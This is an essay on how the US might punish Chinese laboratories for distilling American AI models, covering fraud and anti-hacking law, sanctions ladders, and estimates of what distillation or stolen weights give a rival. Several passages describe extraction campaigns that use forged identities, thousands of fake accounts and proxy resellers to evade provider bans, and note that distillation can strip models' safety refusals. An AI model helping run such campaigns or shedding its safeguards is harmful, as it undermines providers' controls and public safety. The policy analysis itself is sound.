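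By the same reasoning, a laboratory that pays full price under a false identity might still commit wire fraud if the provider would have refused to sell to it under its real name. Prosecutors would have to show that the lie was material, meaning roughly that it mattered to the provider's decision, though the Court did not settle how much it has to matter. Prosecutors would also have to show that the laboratory obtained property. In 2023 the Court rejected a theory of fraud in which the property was information the victim needed for its business decisions. Neither case decided whether a model's answers count as property.

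### Four cases

A company might open an account in its own name, pay its bills and train a rival model on the answers. The provider knows who this customer is and can close the account or sue for breach of contract. Legal Layer, in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a legal guide for software developers, thinks knowingly breaching a ban on distillation might also support a trade secret claim, but accepts that a court could treat it as only a contract dispute. A red line based on fraudulent access would leave the provider to deal with this customer, which seems right.

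Few Chinese laboratories can be that customer, because the leading American providers do not sell to users in China. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market that serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists there as well as AI companies. It supplies foreign phone numbers and forged identity documents, and sometimes recruits people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person. On a strict reading, a student who uses one of these accounts has crossed the line. Fedasiuk would spare the student by limiting punishment to "industrial-scale" campaigns, but he gives no number, so the government would still have to decide how many prompts are too many. This is one of the problems that the break-in line avoids.

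The line fits best when a firm runs thousands of false accounts. Anthropic, for example, accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. A firm that replaces each account as the provider bans it can hardly claim it thought its access was allowed. The legal case against the firm is weaker for accounts it opened before the first ban.

The line also covers a spy service that logs in with a stolen employee password. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* treats a thief who uses a stolen password as the standard example of access without authorisation. The line applies whether the spies copy weights or a memo about training methods. But it also puts the theft of a complete model in the same category as a batch of false accounts, so the government would need another way to decide how severe the penalty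 should be.

The result changes if the spies bribe the employee to copy files the employee is already allowed to open, because nobody has forged an identity or evaded a ban. The Congressional Research Service notes that, after Van Buren, an employee with permission to view business records does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by obtaining them to sell to a foreign government. Trade secret law still applies, as it did to Linwei Ding, but a red line defined only by fraudulent access would not cover a bribed engineer who took the weights. A government would have to add insider theft separately.

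A red line against fraudulent access works worst for a firm that buys transcripts. Uren reports that some resellers who give Chinese users access to American models also sell logs of those users' prompts and the models' answers to Chinese developers for distillation. The buyer never opens an account with the provider, agrees to its terms or contacts its servers.

A ruling from August 2026 suggests that anti-hacking law would be hard to use against that buyer. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the court found that the customers had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not, partly because Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The ruling was preliminary and left other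 legal claims open, but a laboratory that only buys transcripts has even less contact with the provider's servers than Perplexity had with Amazon's.

The laboratory would be in more trouble if it had commissioned the prompts. In the Facebook case, the Ninth Circuit said that a company could not escape liability by enlisting a third party after losing permission. But when a reseller sells logs left over from other customers' work, the fraud served someone else's purposes. Legal Layer says that a buyer may be liable for using a trade secret if it had reason to know that someone obtained it improperly, but that this is very hard to prove once others have cleaned, mixed and repackaged the data. Two laboratories could therefore train on the same transcripts, with only the one that commissioned them facing retaliation.

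### Middlemen, crime and company rules

Intermediaries in third countries make this problem worse. Fedasiuk concedes that a determined laboratory could hide its campaign behind resellers or data-labelling firms abroad, much as Chinese companies have bought restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. He would add these intermediaries to the Entity List, as the Commerce Department already does with companies that tranship restricted goods. This would not close every route, but he expects it to push distillers towards routes that are slower, more expensive and smaller in scale.

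Uren is more doubtful, because the grey market is profitable, has many kinds of customer and would probably adapt to anything short of a ban on everyone's access. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a congressional investigation found Chinese users kept access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after American laboratories tightened their controls. Uren thinks penalties against named AI companies would be a stronger deterrent, because a company like Alibaba has American investors and operations to protect. But he doubts that the US government would accept the damage to its relations with China.

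Supporters of the break-in line can also object that states rarely retaliate over fraud. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, believes campaigns with thousands of fraudulent accounts probably violate computer fraud law, but prosecutors can seldom reach defendants in China. But governments sometimes go beyond prosecution. According to Uren's newsletter, in mid-2026 the US seized cloud infrastructure used by the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate involved in online scams, and imposed further sanctions on it.

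Huione, however, is a precedent for punishing a company, not the country where it operates. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), wrote in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies had distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is well short of direction or control, so on that evidence the US could defend sanctions against the companies much more easily than a cyber operation against the Chinese state.

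The line would also give private companies a say in American foreign policy. Anthropic described the false accounts it found as violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions, and the security agencies likewise linked "unauthorized access" to the companies' terms of use. The Ninth Circuit has pointed out that website owners can change their terms at any time without notice. If a laboratory stopped serving another country, customers there who kept using its service under false addresses could cross an American red line.

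Supporters can reply that trespass works similarly. An owner decides whom to exclude, and the state decides what to do about people who ignore the owner. The government could also define the offence itself, for instance as forging identity documents or continuing to use a service after an individual written ban, so that breaching a company's terms would not be enough to trigger retaliation. Fedasiuk wants official criteria for which activity poses an unacceptable risk to national security, which could add another safeguard. Those criteria would have to be public for a foreign laboratory to know where the line was.

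## The case for punishing every large loss of capability

On a third view, the US should be equally willing to respond however a rival obtained the capability, and should respond more severely the more it has lost. If a Chinese laboratory catches up with the best American models, the US has lost the same lead whether the laboratory copied a weights file, read a stolen memo or trained on ten million of those models' answers.

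Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, comes close to this view in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, published in March 2026. He argues that the government has its own interest in keeping American capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, whatever the merits of the laboratories' complaints. His reasons concern the harm, but the campaigns he wants to punish are ones that used false accounts and evasion, so his trigger for punishment still depends partly on the route and is close to Fedasiuk's.

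American law already allows officials to respond to harm without showing theft. To put a company on the Entity List, they need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that its activities threaten national security or foreign policy interests. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, in January 2025 for developing AI that helped to modernise China's military.

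### Khawam's three steps

Khawam would begin by adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. In January 2026 the Trump administration began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, and a listing would rule out such sales to these three companies. He would make a narrow exception for talks on AI safety. He accepts that companies can get around a listing. Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres abroad, carry their training data to clusters in Southeast Asia, and have set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of a listing.

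Even this first step has stalled. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held back. As of mid-2026, Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026).

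In the second step, the president would declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main legal basis for American sanctions. Khawam prefers a new order to the existing one on cyberattacks, which offers full blocking sanctions but nothing milder. The new order would forbid American cloud companies to supply the listed laboratories with computing power for training. It would also freeze the assets of executives, researchers and engineers who took part in a campaign, and of the proxy operators who supplied the accounts. Alongside the order, the government could restrict the laboratories' access to American investors and add the laboratories to the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies.

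If the laboratories still did not stop, the third step would freeze their own assets and cut them off from American business. These sanctions would automatically cover any company they owned at least half of. Foreign cloud companies and data-centre operators that kept serving the laboratories would risk the same sanctions.

At each step the US would state what would ease the pressure, such as verifiable commitments to end the campaigns and dismantle the networks of false accounts. Khawam thinks that starting with full blocking would provoke retaliation and give up leverage. In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a follow-up from May 2026, he adds that sanctions should remain at the president's discretion, because a president who can delay a penalty or tie it to the other side's conduct can use it to bargain.

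He does not explain how a laboratory could prove that it had stopped. If suspicious traffic fell, an American provider would not know whether the laboratory had given up, hidden its accounts better or started buying transcripts from resellers.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a similar series of escalating penalties. The middlemen who operate proxies would face full blocking first, while the laboratories would lose access only to American cloud and model services. The State Department would tell Beijing and the named laboratories which conduct would trigger each penalty. CNAS also points out a gap in Khawam's first step. Commerce does not currently treat cloud computing or a model's answers as controlled exports, so a listing might not stop an American company from selling answers to a listed laboratory.

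### How China could answer

Khawam thinks Beijing's most obvious reply would be to target American AI laboratories, but they do little business in China. He worries more about retaliation through minerals, because the US cannot separate meaningful quantities of heavy rare earths itself.

One of his second-step measures has since been partly tried. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to the 1260H list. Two weeks later China imposed restrictions on 56 American entities, and Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes this as a likely response to the listing. China put 10 of the entities on its export control list and barred the other 46 from government procurement, according to Seth's *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (2026).

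In November China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the US enforced a new rule on remote access to AI chips (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). The following week Beijing instead extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) interpreted this as a decision to preserve the trade truce while keeping the option to retaliate.

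Khawam advises justifying each step by documented conduct rather than rivalry, publishing the conditions for reversing it, and preparing contingency plans. That might make the sanctions look less hostile, but it would not reduce US dependence on Chinese minerals. China's restraint so far is some evidence that it responds to small steps in a limited way, but little evidence of how it would react if the US tried to cut a leading laboratory off from the world's banks.

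The third step would also conflict with new Chinese law. Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026) describes rules that let Chinese authorities forbid companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions and restrict market access for those that comply anyway. A cloud company in Singapore with customers in China might then face a penalty from Washington if it kept serving DeepSeek and one from Beijing if it stopped.

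### Matching the penalty to the loss

A ladder of penalties like Khawam's gives a laboratory that has already crossed one line a reason not to go further, whereas under a single threshold it would have nothing more to lose. If a laboratory on the Entity List for distillation then stole weights, the US could still freeze its assets. A ladder could also address the problem in *AI 2027*, where a thief who expects the same penalty for any model has reason to wait for the best one.

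But Khawam's penalties rise as a laboratory persists, however much or little it has gained. To match penalties to losses, a government would have to go further than he does. It might, for instance, put a laboratory on the Entity List for a campaign that improved one skill, and go straight to full blocking for the theft of a leading model's weights. It would then need a way to measure losses.

The number of exchanges is the easiest thing to count, but it produces an odd ranking of offenders. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another Washington think tank, gives Anthropic's figures: at least 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. If penalties followed volume, DeepSeek would receive by far the lightest. Yet SCSP found documented Chinese state use of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba,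 and only indirect state ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. A government that cared about military use would rank DeepSeek well above MiniMax.

Capability gained would be a better measure than volume. CNAS explains that measuring it would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled answers. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require the Chinese laboratory's own model and data, which outsiders don't have. The result would also come only after the laboratory had gained the capability. A laboratory therefore could not know beforehand how much it could take before facing a heavier penalty, and the US could not confirm the loss in time to prevent it.

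CNAS replies that policymakers cannot wait for complete information. It argues that technically proficient companies in a fiercely competitive market keep running these campaigns, and that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the campaigns were not worthwhile. The inference is reasonable, but it shows only that the answers are worth more than they cost to collect, which can be far less than the cost of training a frontier model. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, acknowledge that the size of the transfer is disputed and say the response may need to scale as understanding improves. Khawam hopes that official assessments, which a bill in Congress would require, will show how much each laboratory depends on distillation, so that the government can adjust its response to each one. Until those assessments are available, the government would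 have to base its response on estimates.

### What the security argument rests on

If the harm justifies the punishment, the case for punishment depends largely on whether the harm is real. Supporters say that distilled models strengthen China's military, lack the original models' safeguards and weaken American chip controls.

Khawam cites Jamestown Foundation research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS adds that a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek. The effects may reach beyond China. Wildeford and Bearman cite an analysis that found Russian military developers adapting DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, for use in Ukraine.

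None of this shows that the militarily useful part of these models came from American ones. DeepSeek has capable engineers, and the Chinese army might have bought its models anyway. SCSP warns that benchmark scores alone cannot distinguish a laboratory's own progress from what it gained by distilling. Khawam writes that extracted capabilities will probably reach the military, but he infers this from the contracts and from China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces.

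The evidence on safeguards is weaker. American developers train their models to refuse requests such as help with biological weapons, and a model distilled from one of theirs can learn its skills without its refusals. Khawam says research suggests that distillation can erode safety training. But a laboratory can also leave safeguards out of a model it built without distillation, so an unsafe Chinese model is not in itself evidence of harm from distillation. Wildeford and Bearman also worry about an indirect effect. Some American companies decide whether to release a model by asking how much danger it adds to what is already available, so a less safe Chinese model could lead them to release riskier models of their own. Wildeford and Bearman present this as a possibility and do not name a release where it happened.

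The argument about chips is that distillation helps Chinese laboratories work around their shortage. Khawam cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74%, against 14% for China. When a Chinese laboratory collects answers from an American model, the computing happens on American servers, and CNAS points out that this leaves the laboratory's own scarce chips free for other work. Nobody has shown how much of the shortage distillation makes up for. Engineering can also make up for some of it. In November 2026, with its larger flagship delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). According to the Business Times, the company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion.

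### Withholding chips from distillers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ties its proposals more closely to chips. Its March 2026 paper, *AI Distillation Attacks*, recommended that the government consider adding distillers to the Entity List and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology explore minimum defensive standards for the industry. The standards would mainly help smaller model providers and cloud platforms that don't know how to detect a distillation campaign.

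IAPS also wanted the government to assess sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The Act requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets that threatens national security or economic stability. It also covers anyone who significantly supported the theft, which could include proxy services. IAPS concedes that treating a model's combined answers as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation, and Khawam leaves the Act aside partly for that reason.

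A follow-up IAPS memo later that spring, also titled *AI Distillation Attacks*, suggested that Congress could avoid the problem by declaring that companies the government identifies as distillers have engaged in activity connected to trade secret theft. The government would then not have to make the property argument that Sokhansanj expects it to lose. The proposal comes close to stretching the law in the way he warns against, although it would apply only to identified foreign companies and not to American laboratories suing one another.

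The memos' main contribution concerns chips, which distillers need in order to train models on the answers they collect. The follow-up asked Commerce to weigh the risk of helping distillers when it considers exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, or Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries. It also asked the White House to state publicly which legal powers it would use against distillers.

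Commerce has since restricted remote access to advanced chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, said the aim was to stop companies getting round existing restrictions. Its announcement did not mention distillation (BIS, 2026).

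The rule slows distillers down but gives them no reason to stop, because it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil. General chip controls also weaken the threat of a listing, Khawam's first step. A listing would hurt a laboratory more if the US were otherwise willing to sell it chips, and each general restriction leaves less to withhold later. IAPS treats chip controls as one layer of defence among several, which makes sense if the goal is to limit what distillers can do, but a government that mainly wants to change their behaviour would have to let them keep access to something they want.

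### Whose gains count

American laboratories built their own models on other people's work, much of it collected from websites without permission. When Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories in February 2026, Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that two months later Musk admitted xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI's lawyers were questioning him at the trial of his lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

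Khawam replies that the Chinese campaigns involved fraud and, like Fedasiuk, that copyright owners can sue American laboratories in American courts. More importantly, he argues that the government's security interest does not depend on the laboratories' innocence. If xAI learns from OpenAI, the capability stays in an American company and the US keeps its lead over China.

That reply is consistent, but it means the same act is harmless when an American company does it and punishable when a Chinese company does. CNAS's definition makes this distinction, since it covers only models developed for a foreign adversary or for companies under that adversary's jurisdiction. A Chinese laboratory could fairly conclude that the US was punishing it for its nationality, which is the impression Khawam wants to avoid.

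The US government's conduct raises a similar question. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, notes that the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. Research she cites found that commercial models refuse up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries, so the military has reason to use training to get around those refusals. Maldonado considers distilling a lawfully licensed model entirely different from fraud, but wants the government to explain publicly how its own practices fit the rules it would impose on others.

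It is also unclear, on this view, which gains are illegitimate. Read literally, "capability gained without paying for it" would include a method learned from a published paper, and certainly whatever a Chinese laboratory gains by downloading a rival's free model and building on it. In his follow-up, Khawam cites research that found capabilities spreading through China's AI industry in this way after a few laboratories had extracted them. A laboratory that builds on a rival's model may have deceived nobody, yet the loss to the US is just as real. Khawam says only that sanctions on named companies cannot easily reach this spread.

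Broad sanctions would also hit American firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google host models from the accused laboratories on their cloud services, and other American firms have built products on Chinese models that anyone may download. Khawam accepts that blocking the laboratories would raise hard questions for these firms. To limit the disruption, he suggests allowing time to wind down existing arrangements and issuing general licences, which permit whole classes of transactions.

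In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Maldonado warns that a badly drafted law could also criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking, or stop American developers from distilling while foreign ones continued unpunished. She objects that the bill in Congress relies heavily on companies' terms of service, which often forbid conduct that poses little risk. She would punish only intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would exempt open-source development, academic research and security testing. She would also require a public summary of the evidence against each company the government names.

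Her definition would protect most researchers, but it does so by making it matter again how the capability was lost. CNAS's definition does the same by requiring unauthorised access. Once a laboratory's conduct had made it liable to a penalty, a government could still base the severity of that penalty on the size of the loss.

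## How much each kind of taking gives the taker

A red line between breaking in and distilling makes most sense if the two do different amounts of harm. If a rival could gain as much from a model's answers as from a copy of its weights, a state that punished only weight theft would protect very little.

### A copy of the weights

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once. RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work. A distiller gets only the skills that appear in the model's answers to its prompts, and still has to train a different model to reproduce them.

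In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post on a thief's possible motives, Banerjee points out that a thief could fine-tune away the model's safeguards and then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. Weight theft also offers everything distillation does, in a better form. A thief who runs the model on their own servers can train another model on its full reasoning traces and token-level probabilities, without risking an account ban.

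Banerjee thinks stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer made it, so they would not help a thief much with building the next one. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because it might repeat the company's methods if prompted. The thief also needs chips to run the model. He doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the hardware to compete with OpenAI on price.

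The weights are worth less to a thief who already has a good model. SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. By that measure, Moonshot would have gained about five points by stealing Fable 5, while a government with no AI industry would have gained its first leading model.

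An unreleased model could be worth much more. Banerjee imagines a company that privately uses a model to do its AI research five times faster. A country that stole this model could speed up its own research in the same way and might overtake the company. Outsiders cannot distill such a model, because they cannot send it prompts.

Stolen weights also lose value as better models appear. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. A year after the theft, a stolen model may work as well as it did at first, but anyone may be able to buy the same performance for a fifth to a tenth of the earlier price.

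The pace may have increased since then. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures on how well the company's models predict OpenAI's own code before any post-training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. If the faster pace continues, a stolen model will fall behind sooner, but a laboratory that had not kept up would also gain more by stealing the newest one.

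### A training secret in numbers

Researchers measure a training method by the computing power it saves, because it has no benchmark score of its own. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines "effective compute" as the computing power a developer uses, multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods and data. A developer that doubles its efficiency can train a model that would previously have taken twice as many chips.

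Estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the threefold figure, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got between fourfold and eightfold, depending on its assumptions, after excluding distilled models. Epoch AI's writer guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, suggests the highest figure, which is for the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached.

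Suppose a laboratory steals a method that triples training efficiency, and that each of its training runs uses $10^{25}$ computational operations. Writing $g$ for the gain and $C$ for the computing power used, its effective compute is

$$C_{\text{eff}} = g\,C = 3\times10^{25}.$$

Without the secret method, the taker would have needed $3\times10^{25}$ operations to train an equally good model, so it saves $2\times10^{25}$ operations on every run. If it makes four such runs before the method is common knowledge, it saves $8\times10^{25}$. It also skips the experiments that led to the method, which could have used a lot of computing, since Epoch AI reports that experiments take up most of a laboratory's computing budget.

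How long the advantage lasts depends on how fast everyone else improves. If the rest of the field becomes $r$ times more efficient each year, it catches up after

$$t=\frac{\ln g}{\ln r}\ \text{years}.$$

A threefold gain is worth a year's lead if the field improves threefold a year, a little under six months at tenfold, and about three months at sixtyfold. Faster progress makes each secret lose its value sooner, but also creates more secrets to steal.

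A stolen training method can help a small laboratory less than it helped the owner. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested a range of published innovations and found that most gave small gains, less than tenfold in total. Most of the historical improvement came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in a run of $10^{15}$ operations, but 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. The experiments stopped far below the size of a frontier training run, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

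Both of those changes are public, so a spy gains nothing by stealing them. The yearly estimates count published advances and better data along with secrets, so they overstate what a thief could take.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance is due to the company that built it. They compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Lasting differences between companies explained 14–18% of the variation in performance. For the best models, computing power alone explained 80–90% of performance. Proprietary technique mattered more among smaller models, where some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

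Besides secret methods, this "secret sauce" includes good datasets, skilled engineers and even distillation from a stronger teacher. But the study could have missed some secrets, because it uses one fixed advantage for each company over the whole period, which leaves out tricks the company discovered partway through. The data also end in March 2025, before laboratories had greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

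*Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that within a few years the key breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, came from a breakthrough of that kind. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Knowing that a method works may be enough to send competitors looking for it. Even a rival that has the full method must start a new training run, which might take three months while the leaders keep advancing.

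Computing power also limits what a thief can do with a secret. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. A secret that tripled training efficiency would leave most of that gap open.

### What a student recovers from its teacher

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 reasoning model and of several smaller "student" models, which it had built by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compared their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). "Active parameters" are the weights a model uses for each token.

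| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student reached about nine-tenths of R1's score on AIME, while the smallest reached little more than a third. On the easier MATH problems, even the smallest came fairly close to R1. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Chinese laboratories may have collected far more than that. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have taken 100 billion tokens from Claude, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates 150–400 billion for MiniMax and Moonshot together, assuming 10,000–25,000 tokens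 per exchange.

These scores come from a favourable case for distillation, because DeepSeek had all of R1's reasoning traces. The leading American companies hide their models' traces or show only summaries. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether summaries were enough by training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on output from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 0.76% to 52–55%, depending on the teacher. On MATH it rose from 1% to only 12–16%. The model started so close to zero that some of its improvement may have come from learning how to set out an answer.

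The same study tested defences that alter a teacher's output to make it less useful for training. A student that gave more weight to the most useful examples scored roughly 50% higher than one that weighted all examples equally. A laboratory that tests a defence only against naive copying will therefore overestimate how well it works.

Other experiments suggest that how much a student gains depends on both its size and the task. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured how often students could complete a teacher's partly finished reasoning. The average rose from 71% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters to 85% at 1.7 billion and 92% at 4 billion. The extra benefit of distillation shrank as the students grew, because larger ones could already do more of the work. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student with under a billion parameters that learned to summarise text closed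 92% of the gap to its teacher on summary length, but only 12% on faithfulness to the original.

None of these experiments used a student anywhere near the size of a Chinese flagship model, so Epoch AI turned to indirect evidence. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat comparable models with a sixth of the training tokens, so distillation explains at most that sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models also do nearly as well as the larger models they are distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Based on this evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of skills, but probably not ten times. For one narrow skill, the saving can be much larger.

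### How much Chinese laboratories owe to it

The September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI makes the strongest official claim for distillation, calling it the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also say that distillers develop models in significantly less time and for less money, but not how much less. They object that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of producing the data it distilled.

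The scale of a campaign shows how much a company wanted the answers, but not how much its model improved. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. GPT-5's answers could have helped only later versions.

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models and writes the Interconnects newsletter, thinks distillation matters less than the agencies suggest and is becoming less important. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that a rival's answers are most useful early in post-training, when a developer gives the model examples to imitate. They can introduce the model to a subject where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics problems. The model then goes through extensive reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems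 itself and learns from the results. Producing those attempts uses most of the computing power, and another model's answers cannot replace them. As laboratories do more reinforcement learning, the examples account for less of the final performance.

Lambert also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and Interconnects notes that some teachers' answers unexpectedly make a student worse. A laboratory therefore has to do its own research to use the answers it collects.

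The two accounts conflict over Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on it, because the two models were released too close together. Both may well be partly right, if Moonshot collected the data but gained little from it. American companies can see in their logs what Moonshot asked for, but neither they nor Lambert can see what it did with the answers.

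Other sceptics, such as Fedasiuk, make weaker claims. Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese labs, but several other factors, including their own innovation, matter at least as much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) describes distillation as an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but not as the main source of Chinese progress.

Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek has some of China's most powerful models, although Anthropic attributed relatively few exchanges to it. This is only weak evidence that distillation matters little, because Anthropic can count only exchanges with its own models and, according to the advisory, DeepSeek also distilled models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

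Much of the disagreement is about what "core" means. Distillation can save a laboratory months of work, even if the laboratory could eventually have reached the same level without it. Saving those months harms a government trying to preserve a lead, so the useful measure is how much longer a laboratory takes to reach the same level when distillation becomes difficult.

### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

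A Reuters story of 26 November 2026, carried by The Business Times, offers partial evidence of how much distillation helps the laboratories that use it. Reuters reported on how Chinese laboratories were coping with stronger defences at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the story, Z.AI had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month, but now hoped to finish it by the end of the year. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

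The new US rule on remote access to chips was only a week old, so it can hardly explain why a model of that size was already late. The delay was about a month at that point. Reuters' source linked it to distillation defences, but they explained only part of it. The source expected the chip rule to delay the model further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later, so the rule might add anything from a few weeks to several months.

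At Moonshot, too, the effect of safeguards is separate from the effect of losing chips. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports a source's statement that safeguards had slowed the company's work, but not by how much. The forecast that the wait between its major releases could double to a year or more applies only if it loses all its overseas chips. The German news report *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites The Information's finding that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Z.AI is less exposed to such a loss because it has begun running its own data centre on Chinese chips.

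On these figures, losing chips would hurt more than losing access to the best teachers, but the comparison is rough because it relies on anonymous sources and much of the chip effect is a forecast. Moonshot also kept distilling by switching to models from Google and Meta, so its experience shows only what happens when a laboratory loses its preferred teachers. Losing all of them could cause longer delays, or produce a worse model on time.

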